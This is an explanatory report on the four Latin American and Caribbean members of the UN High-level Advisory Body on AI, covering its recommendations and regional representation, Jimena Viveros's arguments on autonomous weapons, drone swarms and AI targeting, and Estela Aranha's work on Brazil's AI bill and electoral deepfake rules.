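# Latin American and Caribbean members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024

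## How the Advisory Body worked and who its four regional members were

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. It could not make rules. Four of its members came from Latin America and the Caribbean: Estela Aranha of Brazil, Maria Vanina Martinez Posse of Argentina, Craig Ramlal of Trinidad and Tobago and Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez of Mexico.

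### Mandate and timetable

Guterres chose the members from over 2,000 nominations for a 12-month term starting 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a draft slide deck with the same title as the final report, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both numbers can be right if some people received more than one nomination.

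*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reprints the body's terms of reference. Governments and the public could nominate candidates, and Guterres was to balance gender, age, geography and expertise. Outside donors paid for the work. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired the body with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

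The Advisory Body had a tight timetable, with a first report due by the end of December 2023 and a second by the end of August 2024. The second could include detailed proposals for a new international AI agency. The members met in New York on 7 and 8 December and published their interim report on 21 December. In a press release that day, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) presented seven functions for international governance as its central proposal, including scanning the horizon for risks and helping countries collaborate on data, computing capacity and talent.

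The members spent the following spring collecting reactions. They met again in Geneva in March and in Singapore in May, held 18 "deep dives" on single topics with more than 500 experts, and received over 250 written submissions. The body released its final report a few weeks late, on 19 September 2024, with a press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024). Drafting had taken less than three months, which gave the 39 members little time to settle their disagreements.

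### The four members, and what their membership proves

The biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describe the posts the four regional members held around the time they joined.

- Estela Aranha, a lawyer for more than two decades, was special adviser to Brazil's Minister of Justice and Public Security and had served in 2022 on the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI regulation.
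- Maria Vanina Martinez Posse, an Argentine computer scientist, held a research fellowship at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona, where she studied how machines can reason with inconsistent and uncertain knowledge.
- Craig Ramlal, an electrical and computer engineer, led the control systems group at the University of the West Indies at St. Augustine, in Trinidad and Tobago, and gave technical advice on AI policy in the Caribbean.
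- Jimena Viveros, a lawyer, was chief of staff to Justice Loretta Ortiz at Mexico's Supreme Court and was finishing a doctoral thesis on AI, autonomous weapons and international peace and security.

All four served in a personal capacity, as individual experts rather than representatives of a government or employer. This was important for Aranha and Viveros, who worked for state institutions. For example, Aranha's statements in meetings did not commit Brazil, and Brazil's official position cannot be assumed to be hers.

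The members called the final report a "majority consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point in it. They affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". Disagreement is visible in at least one place, a passage on the social effects of AI. There, "some Advisory Body members", who are not named, hold that an AI trained on a person's own data and acting as that person's main intermediary could be a turning point for human beings.

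Membership is decent evidence that a person accepted the general direction of the report, but weak evidence that they agreed with any particular sentence. It also doesn't show who proposed an idea or who lost an argument over it. That information has to come from the members' own articles, speeches or interviews.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

The final report contains seven recommendations:

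1. An international scientific panel on AI would publish a yearly survey of capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with quarterly digests and extra reports when new risks appear.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments and other interested parties together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare rules and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.
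3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, and would look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that offer expertise, computing power and training data.
5. A global fund for AI would help to pay for such resources in countries that cannot obtain them alone.
6. A global AI data framework would set common definitions and principles for training data, together with model agreements for sharing it.
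7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

None of these would give the UN enforcement powers. The terms of reference had left room for an international AI agency, and some of the groups that the members consulted had asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth". The members declined to recommend one for the time being. Their consultations had persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Commenters on the interim report had also pointed out that countries would have to agree on treaty obligations before an agency could police them. And the members wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

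The members also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. They did not expect AI weapons to be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

They seem to have recognized some tension in their position. They warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, and named developments that might justify a stronger institution, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or trace back to a person, company or state. Until then, the scientific panel could monitor the risks. Two of their reasons, the lack of appetite and the one-year horizon, concern what governments would accept in 2024 and leave open whether an agency would do any good, so a member could join the consensus and still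 want one.

### How far the region had a voice

In its September 2024 press release, the Advisory Body described itself as the "most representative expert group" in the world. Whether that holds for Latin America and the Caribbean depends on what representation means. It can mean a headcount, the share of seats, signatures or survey answers that come from a region. It can also mean a mandate, where people in the region choose someone to speak for them and can hold that person to account, but this is not as easy to measure as a headcount.

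The members counted the states that had joined none of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven included the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, those of the Group of 20, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 25 of 33 states had joined none, compared with 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe and 0 of 29 in the group of Western countries. The sample excludes purely regional initiatives, so a state that had joined none of the seven may still have worked on AI with its neighbours.

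The Advisory Body itself does poorly by the same calculation. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives nationalities for everyone except Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The other figures come from the annexes to the final report.

| Measure | Latin America and the Caribbean | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN member states | 33 | 193 | 17% |
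| Seats on the Advisory Body | 4 | 39 | 10% |
| Respondents to the expert survey on AI risks, May 2024 | 30 | 348 | 9% |
| Respondents to the survey on AI opportunities, August 2024 | 8 | 121 | 7% |
| Consultations in 2024, by region | 3 | 47 | 6% |

Seats in proportion to the number of states would have given the region six or seven members. Africa fell short by a similar margin, with six seats for 54 states, while nationals of the Western group's 29 states held 14. This comparison counts states because the UN does so when it votes and the members did so when they criticised others. It is a crude measure, since it gives Saint Kitts and Nevis the same weight as Brazil, and the region's proportional share by population would be smaller.

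The three consultations listed under "Latin America" were a youth summit on digital rights on 13 March, a Group of 20 meeting on the digital economy in Brazil on 17 April, and a session with the Group of Latin American and Caribbean States on 21 May. Only the last was a meeting with the region's governments as a bloc. Europe had 15 entries, and another two were listed under Eastern Europe. The Advisory Body's members also briefed all UN member states together several times, so the region's diplomats had other chances to listen and object.

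Regional background probably matters a little for the content. In the risk survey, respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean rated their concern about harm to workers at 3.96 out of 5, about half a point above the average for all respondents. They were also more worried than average about states using AI in war and about human rights violations. The sample had only 30 people, so these gaps are approximate.

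The four members had no mandate from the region. The Secretary-General appointed them, and they did not represent even their own employers. Members' nationalities also did not always match where they worked. Martinez is listed as Argentine but worked in Spain. The same list places Manyika under Zimbabwe and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of the AI company OpenAI, under Albania. The "33 countries" in the UN's description match the nationalities on the list, so the figure counts nationalities rather than places of work.

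Members' nationalities and careers still matter. Martinez had worked for CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and taught at the University of Buenos Aires. Ramlal had coordinated work on open-data strategies for Caribbean countries. People with that experience can point out problems that colleagues from other regions might never encounter, and because they serve in a personal capacity, they are free to contradict their own governments.

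Four experts could not cover 33 states, and the choice of countries made that harder. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico all belong to the Group of 20, whose AI principles are among the seven initiatives in the sample. The 25 states outside every initiative therefore had at most one national, Ramlal, among the 39 members.

### What governments did next

Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, a scientific panel and a dialogue, became institutions within two years. Heads of state agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, adopted on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report appeared. This timing suggests that the Advisory Body influenced the decision more through its interim report and consultations than through its final report, although Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation.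 IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, a news item from a research institute on sustainable development, had described contributing to the Compact negotiations as part of the plan from the start.

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Governments scaled back the original proposals. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, although the Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, and the panel must produce one annual report that does not prescribe policy. The Assembly also allowed no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Advisory Body would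 not have met this limit because it had three American members.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. None of the Advisory Body's 39 members, including the four from the region, is among the 40 listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The region again has four seats, or 10 per cent, almost exactly the same share as before: Loreto Bravo of Chile, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis. Again, one of the four works abroad; Ottley is at a university in the United States. All four are computer scientists, whereas the region's members on the Advisory Body included a lawyer.

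Governments from the region had a larger part in the diplomacy. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the 2025 resolution. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, as the United Nations (2026) had announced. Unlike the experts, these diplomats had a mandate, though it came from their own governments or the bloc they spoke for.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries, far more than took part in any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body sampled. The panel presented its first report there and, IISD reported, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI. The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in part in the UN Innovation Network's *UN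 Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four points of emerging agreement, one of which is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and govern AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly confined both the Dialogue and the panel to the non-military domain, so military AI, the subject of Viveros's thesis, is on neither agenda.

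## Jimena Viveros on autonomous weapons and AI targeting support

Jimena Viveros came to military AI through criminal courts and disarmament. According to *Jimena Viveros*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), she worked at the International Criminal Court, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the UN mission in Colombia that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas. In Mexico she has worked at the Supreme Court and held senior posts at the security ministry and the federal tax prosecutor's office. Her doctoral supervisor at the University of Cologne is the international lawyer Claus Kreß. She is also a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea set up, and runs a consultancy on AI, peace and security.

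### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him. Viveros Álvarez (2022), in *La inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad internacional de los Estados*, asked whether a state would have to answer for a death like this. Her argument has four premises:

1. A state can act only through people, so international law holds it responsible when someone working for it, or under its control, commits the wrongful act.
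2. A machine is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility itself.
3. Systems that learn from data reach decisions by routes that even their programmers cannot reconstruct, and control over them passes from developer to army to operator.
4. If nobody had decisive control over the killing, there is no person through whom to trace it to the state.

Lawyers call the result the accountability gap. Its size depends on the facts, and Viveros goes through several cases, drawing on a 2021 lecture by the legal scholar B. Boutin. If a soldier really controlled the weapon, the state is responsible in the ordinary way, even if the soldier disobeyed orders. In 1929, for example, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two of its soldiers murdered a Frenchman who had refused them money. If only the manufacturer had real control, the link to the state may be too remote. If the operator's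 supervision was a formality but generals or ministers chose to deploy the weapon, their decision can link its actions to the state. With no human control at all, direct attribution would work only if the law treated the weapon as an agent of the state, and Viveros sides with critics who think this wrongly treats a machine as a person.

Viveros's solution avoids the gap by relying on duties states already have. They must prevent violations, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to review the legality of new weapons. In her view, a state that neglects these duties is responsible for its own failure, whatever the machine did. Her precedent is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found that Iran was already responsible before it endorsed the occupiers, because it had failed to protect the building.

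Viveros admits that a state would not be responsible if it took reasonable precautions and the weapon killed the farmer anyway. She therefore suggests looking at strict liability, as in environmental law, under which a state could be responsible simply for taking the risk.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research raised the main objection on a panel with Viveros in December 2024. She said that commanders who authorise force always keep some responsibility, even when they don't know how the software reached its recommendation, according to the transcript published as Digital Watch's *WS #184 AI in Warfare* (2024). *State International Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons and Cyber Operations* makes the related objection that the law has no "gap" here, and that the difficulty is proving who did what when the technology is opaque and supply chains are scattered.

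Much of this seems right, and Viveros's own cases partly support it. Armed forces are an organ of the state, and somebody in them decides to switch the weapon on, so there is almost no gap in state responsibility when an army uses it. A gap remains for individual guilt, because war crimes generally require a guilty mind, the requirement named in the title of *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes* (2021). If a commander trusted a well-tested weapon and it killed a farmer, the commander did not intend that death.

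The closest Viveros came to answering Afina was in an article on targeting, three months before Afina's remark. She complained that militaries escape accountability by claiming they "believed" a system was reliable. If that excuse works, a commander's responsibility on paper won't help the farmer's family much. In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI similarly said that people often remain legally accountable for decisions to automate, but that the mechanisms for holding them to account may develop too slowly.

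### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In an April 2024 article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez argued that large groups of coordinated armed drones belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Viveros starts from the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, which she quotes as worded in a 1977 General Assembly resolution. It covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other listed weapons.

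Her argument depends on three more premises. First, the drones in a swarm share information and act as one, so it makes sense to judge the swarm as a single weapon. Second, swarms can grow from a few drones to thousands, and at some size they could kill as many people as the listed weapons do, whatever munition they carry. Third, no operator could keep control of thousands of drones at once, so a large swarm would be unpredictable and therefore indiscriminate.

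The last premise is irrelevant under the definition, which is based on destructive effect. Landmines also cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, but they are not considered weapons of mass destruction.

Whether a swarm meets the definition depends heavily on its size, as a rough estimate shows. In 2016 the United States tested 103 small Perdix drones together in California. If a swarm of that size carried explosives, lost nothing to air defences and killed two people per drone, about 200 people would die. An ordinary air raid can kill as many. On the same generous assumptions, 10,000 drones would kill 20,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb killed more, but the definition also allows a comparison with chemical weapons, and the 1988 gas attack on Halabja in Iraq killed around 5,000. The larger swarm therefore plausibly meets the definition. The smaller one doesn't, and Viveros accepts that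 a small cluster falls short. She adds that if such a cluster carried a nuclear or chemical payload, the drones would only be the delivery vehicle.

However, 10,000 artillery shells could pass the same test. Viveros could answer that shells don't coordinate, but coordination might make a swarm less destructive to civilians. Ten thousand drones could in principle spread out over an armoured division and spare the town next to it, which an atomic bomb cannot do. A commander might also keep meaningful control without steering each drone, by limiting where and when the swarm operates and what kinds of target it can attack.

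Viveros anticipated part of this. She wrote that developers may say the AI can tell military from civilian targets, but that its biases and brittleness (its tendency to fail in situations unlike its training data) make it unpredictable. Because the drones exchange data continuously, one that misidentified a school bus as a target could cause the whole swarm to target school buses. This is a real concern specific to swarms, but she cites no test of how often such errors happen, and a hypothetical case can't support her conclusion that these weapons would "never" pass a legal review.

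Her legal argument also overreaches in places. She relies on two judges to describe weapons of mass destruction, Shahabuddeen and Cançado Trindade, and both were writing in dissent. She holds that deploying a swarm of this kind would be an international crime, and proposes that any weapon of mass destruction would meet the conditions for crimes against humanity. But those crimes require an attack directed against civilians, as she notes, so a swarm of any size sent against a column of tanks would not qualify.

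Viveros concedes that the label would not ban anything directly, but she hopes the stigma would deter governments and eventually lead to a prohibition. Treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off the seabed would apply to swarms at once, though few people worry about swarms there. By December 2024 she was making a more modest claim, which is much easier to defend. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), she said at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that swarms "could have the potential" to be weapons of mass destruction.

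### AI targeting support

Viveros thinks AI targeting support could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons, even though it only recommends targets and a person decides whether to attack. She made this argument in September 2024 in *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Target Identification*, on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Rules of engagement require attackers to be reasonably certain that a target is legitimate. Targeting software looks for similarities between its training data and what it detects on the battlefield. Viveros Álvarez writes that it might, for example, flag a man as an enemy because he went to school with one, or class all ambulances as targets because fighters misused one. Developers cannot test every battlefield situation in a laboratory, and armed forces often keep the details of their systems secret, so outsiders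 can't check them.

The person who approves the strike may fail to catch these errors, because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestion without verifying it, a habit known as automation bias. The software can also propose targets faster than staff can examine them. Viveros calls this "mass production targeting", and fears that it reduces human control to pressing a button. Ram Mohan, a technology executive who spoke alongside her at the Internet Governance Forum, pointed out that reviewers who don't understand how a system reached its conclusion can rely only on their intuition.

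Supporters reply that precise systems could spare civilians, for instance by warning that a building is a school. Human analysts make mistakes too, especially when tired or frightened, so the fair comparison is between staff with the software and staff without it.

Viveros responds that advertised success rates can mislead because some systems keep changing as new data come in. She adds that even a low error rate would put thousands of civilians at risk if the software proposes enough targets.

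The second answer is better. A team that approved 50 targets a day and got 4% of them wrong would make two mistakes a day. Software that halved the error rate but raised the number of targets to 1,000 would lead to 20 mistakes, while keeping to 50 targets would lead to only one. The number of mistakes therefore depends heavily on whether armies use the software to choose targets more carefully or to hit more of them. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), an earlier article for the same blog, examined both promised benefits, less harm to civilians and a faster tempo, which conflict in this example. Viveros gives no measured error rates for people or software. She makes a good case that the technology is risky, but doesn't show that it is ineffective.

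It is also unclear what she wants armies to do. She calls effective human judgement a "hard requirement", yet says preserving it is currently very difficult, "if not unattainable". Together, these statements amount almost to a call for a ban. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl took a milder view in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog. They proposed preserving human judgement by limiting how armies design and use such systems.

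### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested this argument. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, although teams working in parallel would have had longer for each. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

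The cause is not established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

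If the press reports are right, Minab closely fits Viveros's argument: poor data, a very fast pace and people who failed to stop the error. But outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed old maps. Minab would be strong evidence for her argument only if investigators showed that the software proposed the school as a target, or that staff skipped a check because they trusted the software. Amodei's point that a human decides doesn't count against Viveros's argument, which already assumes this.

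### Box 3 and the peace and security sessions

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI set out its views on military AI mainly in Box 3 of its final report, a single page on national and international security. It wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. It counted 120 states in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to follow up the call by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president to complete negotiations by 2026. It also wanted states to make manufacturers review their weapons, and to keep powerful systems away from criminals and terrorists.

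Under her own name, Viveros has argued for red lines, a treaty by 2026 and controls on non-state groups. Box 3 of the report does not mention swarms, though, and its red line applies to systems that select and engage targets on their own, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets. Elsewhere in the report, however, the members listed "AI-assisted targeting" among the risks to human dignity and agency.

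She disagrees with the final report most about enforcement. Two months after the report was published, Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Why Should the UN "Govern AI for Humanity"*, called for binding rules and an international "Guardian" with powers to monitor, verify and enforce them. The majority consensus had not gone as far as recommending such an agency. She also rejected the practice of regulating civilian AI first, because the same system can serve both civilian and military purposes.

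Viveros models the Guardian partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yet she told the Internet Governance Forum that AI is cheaper than nuclear technology and harder to trace. The Advisory Body had already doubted the comparison for much the same reasons. She doesn't explain how inspectors would overcome these problems.

Viveros's account is decent evidence that she fought to get military AI into the report, but it doesn't show how much of Box 3 she wrote. In the Digital Watch transcript, she says that including the military domain at all "was a struggle" and that she led the consultations on peace and security, though ICRAC lists her as co-lead. The Advisory Body held three expert sessions on the subject, on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024, and no other topic had more than two. Both she and Box 3 describe AI as "repurposable", but she could just as easily have picked up the word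 from the drafts as added it, and Martinez has also written on military AI.

### The treaty in December 2026

The year is ending without a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts in Geneva. The UN and the Red Cross first made their joint call in October 2023 and issued another in August 2026.

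Viveros supports a two-tier treaty that would ban weapons unable to comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Ernst Noorman, a Dutch ambassador whose colleague chaired the expert group, told the Internet Governance Forum that the group was working towards the same two-tier approach. On the same panel, Chris Painter, a former US cyber ambassador, doubted that governments could agree within two years, given their rivalries and the speed of the technology.

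Painter was right. The expert group's year led up to the convention's review conference on 16–20 November. Before the conference, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would discuss there what could form the basis of a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. At the halfway point, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is fewer than the 120 in Box 3, but the convention has fewer members than the UN, so support has not necessarily fallen.

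The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and failed to launch negotiations. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. A later meeting could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but a single government could block that too.

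Supporters could turn to the General Assembly, where a majority can act without Russia's consent. In December 2024, Viveros had welcomed the Assembly's growing role. In favor of staying in Geneva, Noorman argued that rules agreed there would have more effect because the expert group includes all the large military powers. An Assembly treaty might arrive sooner, but Russia could refuse to join it.

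Neither route would necessarily cover AI targeting support software, which Viveros considers the wider danger. Diplomats have focused on autonomous weapons for years, and a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) treats the place of AI targeting support in their talks as an open question.

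## Estela Aranha on rights and the regulation of AI

Estela Aranha came to AI through data protection. She chaired the data protection commissions of the Brazilian Bar Association and of its Rio de Janeiro branch. According to her United Nations biography, after her year on the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, she joined a second Senate commission that was updating the Civil Code for new technologies. As special adviser at the Ministry of Justice, she worked on digital rights policy, mainly for platforms and AI. Amantéa writes in *Quem é a ministra do TSE que provocou cancelamento do debate* (2026) that Aranha also took over the ministry's digital rights secretariat in 2023.

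Aranha has since advised the Presidency on AI and international relations. In February 2025 she joined the staff of the president of the Superior Electoral Court, which organises Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. President Lula appointed her to the court itself that July, to one of the two seats, out of seven, held by lawyers from outside the judiciary. Her first term runs from 1 August 2025 to 1 August 2027, according to the court's own list, *Justices*.

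### The commission's draft law

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge who now sits with Aranha on the electoral court, chaired the Senate's 18-member commission. The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The draft was joint work, as the Advisory Body's report was, so Aranha's membership doesn't show which parts of it she wanted.

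The draft combined risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under risk-based regulation, a provider has more obligations the more harm a use of its system could cause. The European Union's AI Act mostly works this way. Rights-based regulation lets people affected by a system make certain demands, whatever the system's risk category.

On the risk side, the draft banned three kinds of use outright:

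- subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their own health or safety
- systems that exploit the weaknesses of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities
- universal scores with which public authorities rank people by their social behaviour or personality, if they use them unfairly or disproportionately to decide who gets goods, services or benefits.

It also restricted remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in the street. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, for instance to find a missing person.

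High-risk uses, the tier below the banned ones, included hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, the courts and border control. Every provider had to assess its system's risk before putting it on the market. If the use was high-risk, the provider also had to document how the system worked, keep automatic logs, test it for reliability and take steps against discriminatory bias. An algorithmic impact assessment had to weigh the system's risks and benefits, and its conclusions had to be public, except for trade secrets. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

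Anyone affected by an AI system could demand to be told that they were dealing with one and ask for an explanation of its decision. If the decision had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, they could also challenge it and ask a human to review it.

### A refused loan

Suppose Ana, a hairdresser, applies for a loan and the bank's software turns her down. Under the commission's draft, the case would go roughly like this:

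1. The bank has to tell Ana that an AI system is involved before she deals with it.
2. She asks why she was refused. The bank has 15 days to answer free of charge and in plain language, and can extend this once by another 15 if the case is complex.
3. The answer must cover the main factors in her case, the data used and where they came from, and how much the system contributed to the decision. It turns out that the software counted a debt she had paid off two years ago.
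4. Ana has the record corrected and challenges the refusal.
5. She asks for a person to review the decision. The bank can refuse only if human review is demonstrably impossible, and then it has to offer an effective alternative.

Credit scoring was on the high-risk list, so the bank would also have had to test the software for bias before Ana applied. If the refusal caused her a loss, she could claim compensation without proving that the bank had been careless.

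The draft would give Ana a chance to find an error she couldn't otherwise see, but not a right to the loan. The bank could correct the record, reconsider and still refuse her. The two halves of the draft also catch different mistakes. A bias test would probably miss an outdated debt in one file, while Ana couldn't tell from her own file that the software rejects twice as many applicants from her neighbourhood as from the next one.

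The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. This version kept some rights for everyone, such as the right to know that an AI system is involved, but reserved the rights to explanation, challenge and human review for people affected by high-risk systems. The change moved the bill towards the risk-based model and made the list of high-risk uses much more important, because a company that kept its product off the list would not have to honour the main individual rights or meet the heavier duties.

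### What human review would cost

The main economic objection predates the AI bill. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause in Brazil's data protection law that would have required a person to review automated decisions. He argued in his veto message that the clause would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. The law still lets people request a review, but the review can itself be automated.

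The strength of this objection depends on how many people ask for a review. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a month, 2% of the applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees, which a lender of that size could easily afford. If half of the applicants asked, it would need nearly 80 employees. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a right people use only when something looks wrong would cost much less than requiring a person to check every decision.

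Documentation and impact assessments are harder to defend on these grounds, since a company with ten employees might have to do almost as much paperwork as a large bank. The draft offered some relief by letting the regulator approve sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision, and by keeping the heaviest duties for high-risk uses.

Human review may also not work at all. Viveros worries that military staff will approve whatever the software recommends, and the same worry applies to a bank clerk. A clerk who has 15 minutes and sees only the machine's score will probably confirm it. The draft's right to an explanation helps because Ana can then point the clerk to the debt that shouldn't be there.

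### AI rules for the 2026 elections

Brazil went into its October 2026 elections with AI rules that came from the electoral court. In December 2025, the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* reported that Congress had not finished legislating on AI for the coming vote, which left the rules to the court (Patriolino and José 2025). A specialist interviewed for the article thought the court had the legal power to make them but was acting mainly because of Congress's inertia.

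On 2 March 2026 the court unanimously banned people from posting AI-modified content on social media in the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it, according to Richter's *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026). Aranha had been on the court for seven months, so she presumably voted for the ban. Outside that window, campaigns could use AI if they labelled it, but they could not use deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or voices of a person) to help or harm a candidate.

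A dispute over what this left open soon reached the court. In July the Liberal Party played an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro at the convention that made his son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, its presidential candidate. The simulated Bolsonaro said he was imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision and asked supporters to welcome Flávio "with open arms", as quoted in TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). A federation of three parties, including Lula's Workers' Party, asked the court to have the video taken down, arguing that it was both an illegal deepfake and campaigning before the official start date.

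On 1 September the court rejected the request by 4 votes to 3, with Aranha in the minority. It also set criteria for banned deepfakes. According to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026), the content must be synthetic, be realistic enough to confuse a voter, and create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

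The majority held that the video was not propaganda. Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, reasoned that a convention is an event for party members and that nobody in the video explicitly asked for votes. The party's online stream of the convention did not automatically change this. The three dissenters answered that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, it became unlawful once it was streamed live on social networks.

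Aranha took a narrower position than the other two dissenters. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports a 5 to 2 vote to limit the ban to propaganda, with Cueva and Floriano de Azevedo Marques against. Aranha therefore seems to have accepted that limit and disagreed about whether a streamed video counts. Cueva also wanted to drop the realism test, so that any synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidate would qualify. He and Aranha had worked on the same draft law in 2022 but disagreed about the rule, which is a good reason not to infer her views from the draft.

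The dissenters seem right about the stream, because a party could otherwise show voters a deepfake by playing it at a convention and broadcasting the event. The majority can reply that parties now stream nearly everything, so the dissenters' rule would leave them almost no private meetings. But that reply is more persuasive for an ordinary speech than for a deepfake of a speech that was never given.

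### A right to authenticity

A few weeks before that ruling, Aranha warned about the advance of AI in politics and defended voters' right to authenticity, according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA*. This is the language of rights-based regulation, which starts from what voters are entitled to rather than from the risk that deepfakes will change a result. Her choice of language is some evidence that she leans towards rights, though someone can believe in a right to authenticity and still want the law to sort AI systems by risk, as the commission's draft did.

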